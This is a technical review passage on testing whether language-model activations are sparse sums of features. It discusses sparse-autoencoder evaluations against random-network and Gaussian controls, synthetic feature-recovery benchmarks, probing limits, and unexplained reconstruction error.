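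To validate the measures, they drew 1,024 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. Each sample had an average of *a* active features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little Gaussian noise. They generated 16,384 samples and fitted 2,048 directions to them. Since the average strength is one half, they took *a*/2 as the correct value.

The nonzero count was too high, but the average coefficient norm and the normalized loss closely followed the correct value up to about 20 (about 40 active features) and then flattened out. Above that point, both measures are about the same for a moderately sparse code as for a much denser one. Doubling the size of the fitted dictionary lowered the limit from 20 to about 16, while doubling the number of true features raised it to about 32. Changing the noise level made little difference.

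They then compared sparse data with 5, 10 and 20 active features against three other distributions:

- a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction
- a Gaussian rescaled so that the lengths of the vectors follow a Cauchy distribution, which gives heavy tails without any preferred directions
- a Rademacher distribution, in which each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability

The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss clearly separated the sparse data from all three control datasets. The nonzero count did not separate the heavy-tailed data from the sparse data, probably because a fixed λ leaves short vectors with few or no nonzero coefficients. The final loss did not separate the Gaussian data from the sparse data. Even the first two measures worked less well with 20 active features in 64 dimensions, because 20 is a large share of the space.

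The distributions cover some important alternatives. The Cauchy version is an extreme scale mixture, so the measures don't simply detect varying vector length instead of sparsity. But unlike real activations, all three distributions have uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance.

### What the language models scored

Most of the measurements on language models concern token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Deng and colleagues took these from four BERT models (Tiny to Medium), three TinyStories models with 1 to 33 million parameters, and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. They fitted 8d directions to each model's embeddings, and the codes explained over 90% of the variance.

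In every model, the normalized loss was much lower than for a standard Gaussian and fell within the range where it had matched the true sparsity of synthetic data. It grew more slowly than the embedding size. BERT embeddings were slightly sparser than TinyStories embeddings. Some of the directions were also interpretable. For example, the three strongest for the token "season" represented television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

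Deng and colleagues tested later layers only in the BERT models, using 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and 16d directions. They chose λ separately for each model so that the codes explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer. All layers tested as sparse. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again. They suggest that the middle layers detect more high-level features and that the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

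This pattern is tentative. The normalized loss is independent of the scale of the activations only if λ changes with that scale, but here λ was the same for all layers of a model. If activations grow from layer to layer, the penalty becomes relatively weaker and more small coefficients remain nonzero. The models are also small by current standards. BERT Medium has eight layers and 512 dimensions, and BERT Tiny has two layers.

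### How a Gaussian can look sparse

If activations score below a standard Gaussian, that is evidence against only one alternative, in which the variance is the same in every direction. Activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, and this alone can produce a low score.

For Gaussian data in 256 dimensions with independent coordinates, a dictionary that contains the positive and negative directions along each axis reconstructs every sample perfectly, so the two normalized measures are equal.

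| Variance of the i-th coordinate | Average coefficient norm |
|---|---|
| Equal for all | about 67 |
| Proportional to 1/i | about 22 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | about 5 |

The last data set has no sparse features, but reading its score as a feature count would suggest that five are active. The score is low because a few coordinates are large at almost every position, whereas sparse features would each be large at only a few positions. A dictionary fitted to the data could lower all three scores further. Deng and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out that uneven variance accounts for much of the gap between the embeddings and the Gaussian.

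The number of samples also matters. GPT-2 small has 50,257 token embeddings of 768 dimensions, so a dictionary of 8d directions is fitted to about eight embeddings per direction. Some of the apparent sparsity could be overfitting, so a fair Gaussian reference needs the same number of vectors.

Deng and colleagues warn that the measures may deteriorate when features far outnumber dimensions, because the data then start to look Gaussian. They tested only 4 and 8 features per dimension. With 10 active features out of 1,024, each feature occurs about 160 times in 16,384 samples, which is enough to learn its direction. With 10 active out of 65,536, each would occur only two or three times, and a dictionary of 2,048 directions could not include them all. The fitted codes would be less sparse even though the activations were just as sparse as before, so a high score can't rule out the sparse linear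 model.

### Controls for a stronger test

Better controls keep more of the real data's properties and remove only what is in question.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | Uneven variance, correlated coordinates | Heavy tails, sparse features |
| The same Gaussian, with each vector rescaled to the length of a real activation | Varying scale as well, with roughly the same covariance | Sparse features |
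| Shuffled coordinates | The distribution of each coordinate | Dependence between coordinates |
| Activations of an untrained transformer | The text, the tokenizer and the architecture | Everything the network learned |

Shuffling coordinates means permuting the values of each coordinate across activations, independently of the other coordinates. In the original coordinates, this also destroys the covariance. Rotating the data onto its principal components first avoids this problem, because the principal components are uncorrelated. If the individual coordinates are mostly near zero, the shuffled data are sparse too. A tie between the real and shuffled data would then mean that d independent sparse coordinates explain the score, so the score is not evidence for an overcomplete dictionary.

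*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings in general need controls of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis of the time found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing against networks with random weights, networks with only one block re-initialized, partly trained checkpoints, and randomly rotated representations. Partly trained checkpoints could show when sparsity appears during training. Rotation doesn't help here, because rotating the dictionary along with the activations gives the same codes and errors.

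Random networks also allow a simple significance test, which compares the trained network's sparsity score with the scores of N networks that have different random weights. If b of the random networks score at least as sparse as the trained one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 random networks, and running more text through a single random network is not a substitute.

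### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the most extensive comparison with untrained networks. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on residual-stream activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in five versions:

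| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with each matrix's trained mean and variance | Trained |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with each matrix's trained mean and variance | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The values before training | The values before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New Gaussian noise at every position |

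They measured reconstruction and *automated interpretability*, in which a language model describes a latent from examples where it fires, then uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. In their main version of the test, the language model receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

SAEs on the random networks often came close to those on the trained network in interpretability scores and explained variance. The noise control had near-chance interpretability and often far lower explained variance. The results held for several dictionary sizes and, on a subset of models, with ten times as much training data. Interpretability scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models than in the largest.

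The noise control helps show where the sparsity comes from. It has trained layers but no fixed vector per token, and the SAEs did badly on it. They did well on the fully re-randomized network, which has random layers but a fixed vector per token. So the scores seem to depend more on consistent token vectors than on trained weights, although the trained layers were also never meant to process noise.

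Trained and random activations can have similar explained variance without being equally sparse. The networks can differ in how unevenly their variance is spread, which changes how much 32 latents can explain even without sparse features. It would be better to compare each network's activations with Gaussian data that has the same covariance, and check whether explained variance exceeds the Gaussian's by more in the trained network than in the random one. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report this comparison.

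The re-randomized versions resembled the trained network more than the step-0 version did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserves the size of the trained weights, which controls how activations grow through the layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of the SAE at random values instead of randomizing the network, so it tests the dictionary and not the activations.

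### Latents for single tokens

Many latents in the random networks fire on only one token. Heap and colleagues give examples that fire on "trainers", "papers" and "small". An SAE on Pythia-6.9B has 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 latents, over five times the model's vocabulary size and enough for several per token. An SAE on Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, which is fewer than one per token. This could be one reason random networks did better in the larger models.

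Replies to the paper made the same point. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token latents are the easiest to explain automatically, since "fires on this token" describes them simply and accurately. Others blamed the evaluation method and expected latents from random networks to be much worse. The paper was originally titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its later title places the problem in the metrics, which is closer to these critics' view.

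Heap and colleagues' own data support the critics on this. For each latent, they measured the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. The entropy rose with depth in the trained network, but in the random networks it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

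The commenters also noted that Bricken and colleagues had already used such a control. They had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. They found many single-token latents, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as code. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

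The contrast between trained and control models is sharper for proteins. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a language model for protein sequences, whose tokens are amino acids. They found up to 2,548 latents per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. When they shuffled the model's weights, they found no such latents, though hundreds still matched single types of amino acid.

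In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used transformers trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. Their board reconstruction score measures how well high-precision latents predict which pieces stand where. Shi and colleagues report that the best chess dictionaries scored 0.85, while dictionaries from a random transformer scored 0.01. A list of moves doesn't state the position of the pieces, so a random network has little information about it.

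These comparisons show that trained networks contain learned information that SAEs can find. They don't test whether the activations as a whole are sparser than a random network's.

### If the sparsity comes from the text

A transformer's input has a sparse code whether or not the model has been trained. Each position holds one token, so apart from any position information, the first activation is one of about 50,000 directions. This direction may be random, but it is the same every time the token occurs.

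Later layers can preserve this structure without having learned anything. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying by a matrix W turns x = Fa + ε into

$$Wx = (WF)\,a + W\varepsilon$$

which has the same code with different directions and different noise. A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, so they tested a small random network with one ReLU layer. They gave it either sparse sums of 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, or Gaussian vectors. Before the network, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the Gaussian data. After it, the difference was much smaller, because the network's outputs looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input.

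The architecture may therefore create some apparent sparsity of its own. Part of the reason could be that random matrices stretch some directions more than others, which makes the variance uneven. Heap and colleagues leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure created by the network matters more in a full transformer.

They also looked at GloVe word vectors, which come from word co-occurrence statistics rather than a transformer. SAEs reconstructed these vectors more efficiently than Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, but the advantage was smaller than for the artificial sparse data. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than Deng and colleagues found for token embeddings.

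The sparse linear model could still be true if a random network scores as well as a trained one. The equation doesn't restrict where the code comes from, so the activations of both networks could be sparse sums. But the result weakens the inference from sparsity to features, because a direction that exists only because a token occurred in the text need not be something the network uses.

The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* illustrates this with a network that receives two numbers, x and y. In the data, the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations also lie on a curve, and a method that uses only activations may present that curve as something the network represents.

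One way to separate the two cases is to look at how the activation affects the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues note that their SAE gets no information about how later parts of the network use its latents. If changing a latent alters the output in a way that matches the latent's description, that effect must come from the network. Commenters on the Apollo post proposed such interventions as a remedy. A co-author of the post replied that interventions give some evidence but can't distinguish a true feature from a direction close to one.

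## Recovering features that are known in advance

Control data show how an SAE scores when there are no sparse features to find. The opposite test uses artificial activations generated from the sparse linear model's equation, with directions and codes chosen by the experimenter. The generation claim is then true by construction, so a failure to find the features must come from the fitting method, or from a setting too crowded for any method to recover them. Interpreting a score requires both tests, because a score supports the sparse linear model only if data that obey the model are more likely to produce it than data that don't.

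Knowing the directions also makes it possible to measure recovery itself. For a true direction $f_i$, one finds the most similar decoder direction $w_j$:

$$r_i = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the dictionary contains the feature's exact direction.

### High explained variance without the right directions

For its synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. This gives 32 features per dimension, compared with about two typically used in earlier toy experiments. The features fire independently, about 20 are active at a time, and their strengths vary moderately around 1. The SAEs have the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). In one version of the data, all features fire equally often. In the other, their rates range from about one sample in 16 to one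 in 300,000, which imitates the many rare latents of real SAEs.

In the table, a feature counts as recovered if $r_i$ is above 0.8. The Matryoshka SAE is a variant in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

| SAE | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
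| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the last three explained about 67% of the variance while missing nearly every feature. With unequal rates, all four explained about 71%, and almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. The second result is easier to understand because, under the rates used, the most frequent 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest.

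The first result seems stranger, but a simple calculation accounts for it. Suppose 3,200 random directions, chosen without using the data, are divided into 20 groups of 160. In 100 dimensions, the best direction in the first group has a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with any given activation, so it removes about 7% of the activation's squared length. The best direction in each later group removes about 7% of what is left, and after 20 groups about 23% remains. This random dictionary therefore explains about 77% of the variance with 20 active latents, more than the trained SAEs did. An SAE's encoder can't search step by step like this, so the comparison slightly favors the random dictionary. Still, in a space this small, explaining 67% of the variance is not evidence that a dictionary contains the true directions.

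TopK's success with equal rates shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. This success is odd because the number of active features varied from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, doesn't allow for such variation. The paper suggests that TopK succeeded because its hard limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to reach. On real activations, TopK had no comparable advantage over versions of itself with random weights, and the paper concludes that its success was an artefact of the toy data.

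### Features in a hierarchy

Independent features are unrealistic, since many properties of text are special cases of others or tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger data set with both kinds of structure. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children. For example, "animal" might have the children "dog" and "bird". A child fires only when its parent does, and more strongly when its parent fires more strongly. At most one sibling fires at a time. There are also weaker correlations between features, apart from those the trees create.

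The SAEs had only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this on purpose, because they expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has latents. This choice makes the test harder to interpret, because when an SAE has too few latents, training rewards it for mixing several features into one latent. The 3,200-feature experiment didn't have this problem.

Each latent served as a detector for the true feature closest to it and received an F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of its firings that are correct) and recall (the fraction of the feature's occurrences it catches). Matryoshka SAEs did best, peaking at about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. Logistic regression, trained on the activations with the true labels, averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

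*Matching pursuit* SAEs explained the most variance but had poor recovery scores. They have no separate encoder and pick their latents greedily, one at a time, much as Deng and colleagues' sparse coding did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance, but the matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their recovery got worse. They were using accidental overlaps to reduce the error.

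The calculation with a blind dictionary predicts this pattern. With 4,096 random directions in 25 groups, the step-by-step search explains about half of any vector's energy in 256 dimensions, but only about 11% in 1,536. A stronger search lowers the error whether or not the directions are right, so an error curve computed with a stronger method than the SAE's encoder, as suggested earlier, would have to be compared with one from a random dictionary of the same size.

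The ranking of SAE types doesn't seem stable. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* repeated its test on the SynthSAEBench data, TopK had the best average recovery (0.64 at an L0 of 20) and Matryoshka the worst (0.31), although Matryoshka explained 77% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of the types they tried, which didn't include plain TopK. The two papers average the cosine similarities differently and may have trained the SAEs differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

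*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same data to check the usual scores for comparing SAEs on language models. It included an oracle whose decoder consists of 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns their exact coefficients. The oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on one common score, which measures how well removing a few latents rids a classifier of a misleading association. Another score, *sparse probing*, measures how well a few latents predict a known property. It tracked true recovery better but stopped distinguishing good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine similarity between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

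### Linearly represented but not linearly readable

Logistic regression did well on these data, but a feature can be part of the weighted sum without any linear probe being able to read it. A linear probe takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector $b_i$. Following Garg and colleagues, one can split its reading into two parts:

$$b_i \cdot x = a_i\,(b_i \cdot f_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(b_i \cdot f_j)$$

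The first part should equal $a_i$, and the second part is interference. The probe vector doesn't have to point in the feature's direction. For example, let $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Using $f_1$ itself as the probe for feature 1 adds a false 0.6 to the reading whenever feature 2 is present at strength 1. The probe $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ gives exactly 1 for $f_1$ and 0 for $f_2$, so the overlap between the two directions causes no interference. But if a third feature had a different direction in the same plane, no probe could read feature 1 and be perpendicular to both of the others. Some interference is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions, and the question is whether it stays small.

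Suppose k features are active with strengths of at most 1, and the probes point along the features. If every overlap has size μ, the interference can reach about kμ. Random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so keeping the error below ε at all times takes a number of dimensions proportional to k², with a further factor that grows with the logarithm of m. Garg and colleagues proved that cleverer choices of directions and probes can't improve on this much. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as

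$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

Nonlinear methods such as L1 recovery need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much. This matters for SAEs because an ordinary SAE encoder computes each latent this way.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put numbers into these formulas, leaving out the unknown constants. For a million features with 100 active at a time, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading needs about 20,000. A typical width of 4,096 is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear reading.

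These bounds cover the worst combination of features, but features are much easier to recover from typical activations. Interference from many random overlaps has mixed signs and partly cancels, so its usual size is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of $k/\sqrt d$. For SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.21 of one feature's strength, which is probably why probes worked so well there. Probes can still fail on unusual combinations. If "French" always occurs with "legal text" in the training examples, a probe for French may partly detect legal text, and the error appears only when the two occur separately, as in a French recipe. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from the sum.

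### Learning the dictionary is the hard part

An SAE can fail because of its dictionary or its encoder. To distinguish these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated noiseless sparse sums and held out some combinations of features for testing. They compared SAE encoders with FISTA, an algorithm that finds a code for each activation separately. FISTA starts with every coefficient at zero, then repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks small ones to zero.

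With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the coefficients at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, as compressed sensing predicts. The average correlation between the recovered and true coefficients was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations of features and at least 0.83 on new ones. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, replacing the encoder with FISTA brought no meaningful improvement, because the SAE's directions were substantially wrong.

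They also tested an older form of dictionary learning, the alternating method that Deng and colleagues used, with FISTA finding the codes. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and up to ten active, the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples. The SAEs didn't reach this level even with more data. But the older method also failed when there were many features. At 5,000 features, its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and at 10,000 the correlation of its coefficients fell to about 0.3. SAEs for language models often have far more latents than that.

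The experiment used 47 dimensions because, in a separate sweep, recovery started to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions for m features with k active. For 100 features with ten active, that is 46. By the same rule, the 3,200-feature experiment needed about 200 dimensions, but it had 100. The exact codes there may therefore have been impossible for any practical method to recover, although TopK's success shows that the directions could be recovered. SynthSAEBench needs about 420 dimensions by this rule and has 768.

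All these activations were sparse sums, yet the SAEs got most of the directions wrong in many of the tests. Poor recovery on a real network is thus compatible with the sparse linear model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis about how networks represent features. That doesn't follow for real networks, where SAEs could also fail because the hypothesis is false, and tests on synthetic data can't rule that out.

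Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried the older method on real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 16,384 directions. On eight text-classification tasks, classifiers that used its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These differences are small, and a code can preserve the information needed for these tasks even if its directions are wrong.

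### SAEs with random weights on real activations

Without known features, one can still ask how much the usual scores depend on what an SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
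- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, but the thresholds and the dictionary learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value stays at 0.8 or above.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests, for example, whether replacing some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the network place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

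| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored almost as high on automated interpretability, at 0.88 against 0.90. Some of its latents had descriptions as abstract as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A researcher who saw only these scores might well conclude that the SAE had found the network's features.

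The paper's summary uses the best handicapped version for each score, but no single version matched the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder did well at probing with one latent but badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. In 30 comparisons per score, across layers, SAE types and a second language model, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Shi and colleagues add that editing scores at the two sites other than layer 12 were all close to 0.5, with or without training, so only the layer 12 results are very informative about editing. They also point out that the handicapped SAEs still learn a good deal, because training adjusts everything that isn't frozen.

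The soft-frozen constraint leaves plenty of room for a latent to align partially with a learned feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value $w_0$ can have the form $0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,v$, where $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $w_0$. Its cosine similarity with something it has learned can therefore be 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. Close alignment is ruled out, since by the paper's calculation the chance that any latent could reach a given feature under this constraint is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, so the learned part mattered for reconstruction. One-latent probing scores hardly changed (0.66 to 0.64), and editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

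The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner test. It scored 0.57 with random directions drawn with the covariance of real activations, and 0.43 with directions drawn uniformly. The step-by-step search with a blind dictionary would explain about 47% in this setting, so 0.43 is about what we would expect from directions unrelated to the data. The trained SAE scored well above that, at 0.85, which is some evidence that its directions fit the activations. However, much of the gain could come from uneven variance, as it could in the comparison with Gaussian data.

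Another editing test shows a much clearer difference between trained and frozen SAEs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* again uses its sentences about givers and recipients. GPT-2 small completes them with the recipient's name, and earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible. To change one fact about a sentence, such as the recipient, the test removes a few latents from these heads' activations and adds a few others. It then checks whether the network makes the same prediction as it would with activations from a sentence where that fact is different. Removing one direction computed from the known names and adding another produced the same prediction in over 80% of cases.

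Changing up to six latents in SAEs trained on these sentences could edit some of the facts, though less reliably than using the known directions. SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse, so learning the directions helped. But the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as SAEs that learned their directions from general web text, which often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. So the test can detect useful learning, but it detected little in the SAEs trained on general web text, which are the kind people usually train. These were early SAEs that the researchers hadn't tuned thoroughly, so newer ones might do better.

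### Board positions in chess and Othello networks

Board games are a test case between synthetic data and language. Although the feature directions of a network trained on chess are unknown, it is easy to work out where the pieces are. Karvonen and colleagues used one transformer trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on randomly generated games of Othello. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work found that a linear probe can recover the board position from its activations.

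Their first measure, *coverage*, checks how well the best single latent detects each property, such as "there is a knight on f3". The other is the board reconstruction score mentioned earlier, in which a property counts as predicted on a new game whenever any latent fires that was right about it at least 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues give these figures for chess:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
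|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SAEs on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The comparison with untrained networks showed that the SAEs found something the chess network had learned. The difference between the SAEs' coverage and board reconstruction scores suggests that they split board features across several narrower latents, as when an SAE has a separate latent for "red circle". For example, a latent that fires for a knight on f3 only in certain openings has high precision but misses most cases, so it adds little to coverage. Several such latents together can still reconstruct the board.

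Even these scores need controls. At the chess network's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs reached a reconstruction score of 0.52, but leaving out the squares that still held their starting pieces reduced it to 0.01. Probes on the random network also scored 0.89 for whether a player may still castle, which the number of moves played partly predicts. A low score can also reflect the network rather than the SAE. On 6 of 15 strategic concepts, the linear probes fell below an F1 of 0.95, and the SAEs did worst on the same concepts, so the network may not represent them clearly.

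Some of these differences would not have shown up in scores that don't use the board. For example, SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than SAEs with 4,096, but reconstruction-based scores did not distinguish them.

SAEs miss features that linear probes can read even when the data obey the sparse linear model exactly, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.98 isn't evidence against the model. The probes' high scores show that the position of each piece is linearly readable, but they aren't strong evidence for the model either. An activation could encode all 64 squares linearly and still have a large remainder that is not a sparse sum of features.

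## Variance that fitted dictionaries leave unexplained

Subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the original activation shows what the SAE misses, even though nobody knows the language model's features. If activations follow a sparse linear model and the dictionaries are merely too small, this reconstruction error should shrink towards small, unstructured noise as the dictionaries grow. Instead, measured errors shrink more and more slowly, and the best-fitting curves level off at around a fifth of the variance. Some papers call the remaining error *dark matter*.

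### Error as dictionaries get wider

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations, each scaled to unit length. They expected the error to approach zero with enough latents, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct anything. But a power law fit the results much better once they added a constant. For n latents with k active, their curve is

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

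The formula holds only when k is much smaller than d. With k = 128 active latents, the first term falls as $n^{-0.22}$, so halving it takes about 23 times as many latents. The constant term is 0.18. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million lowers the predicted FVU from 0.34 to 0.23. Raising k from 32 to 512 lowers the constant term only from 0.20 to 0.16.

Gao and colleagues don't claim to fully understand the constant, but they hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly with width. Gaussian noise would be the extreme case. They trained SAEs with k = 32 on 768-dimensional Gaussian data and found an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes 3% of the error on noise but 16% on GPT-2 activations.

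The steeper exponent suggests that GPT-2's activations have structure that a larger dictionary can learn. The flatter exponent suggests that the constant, where the curve seems to level off, may be error that is still falling slowly. Making the dictionary 64 times wider reduces the error on noise by only 15%, so the decline could be too slow to notice at the sizes people train.

The Gaussian noise has equal variance in every direction, as in Deng and colleagues' comparison, and a rough calculation shows why this matters here too. When a step-by-step search uses n random directions in D dimensions, each step multiplies the remaining energy of a Gaussian sample by about $n^{-2/D}$, so the error after k steps scales as $n^{-2k/D}$. For k = 32 and D = 768, the exponent is −0.08. The trained SAEs, which have weaker encoders, had an exponent of −0.04. But Gaussian data confined to 250 of the 768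 dimensions would have an exponent of about −0.26, the same as GPT-2's activations, without containing any sparse features.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vectors directly, because a constant in a fitted curve doesn't show what the unexplained variance consists of. They used publicly released SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They left out the first 200 positions of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit linear regressions and 97,000 to test them.

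With $e = x - \hat x$ for the reconstruction error, the two regressions were

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx v \cdot x + c, \qquad e \approx Bx + b$$

The first predicts only the size of the error. Its R² on the test data was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, but it was low in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. The length of the activation, the number of active latents and the model's loss on the token all predicted error size significantly less well, and the identity of the token did better only in the first few layers.

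The second regression predicts the whole error vector. Its R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx + b, *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same for a given L0. In some other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens.

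B seems to do more than lengthen the SAE reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations in the Gemma collection. If B only restored the missing length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues write that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable, based on an average of the separate R² values for its d coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that such an average isn't a share of the total error variance. For example, if an error has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the regression predicts nothing of the first and all of the second, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 1% of the total variance.

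### How firm the floor is

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues also fitted a power law plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

Every eightfold increase in n roughly halves the second term.

| Latents | Falling part | Total FVU | Floor's share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 | 74% |
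| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 85% |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.014 | 0.20 | 93% |

If the curve is right, getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 47 million latents. The released SAEs stop at about one million, so the floor is an extrapolation, and it is quite sensitive to small changes in the data. If the FVU at one million latents were 0.01 lower, a curve of the same form through the first three rows would have its floor at 0.12 instead of 0.19.

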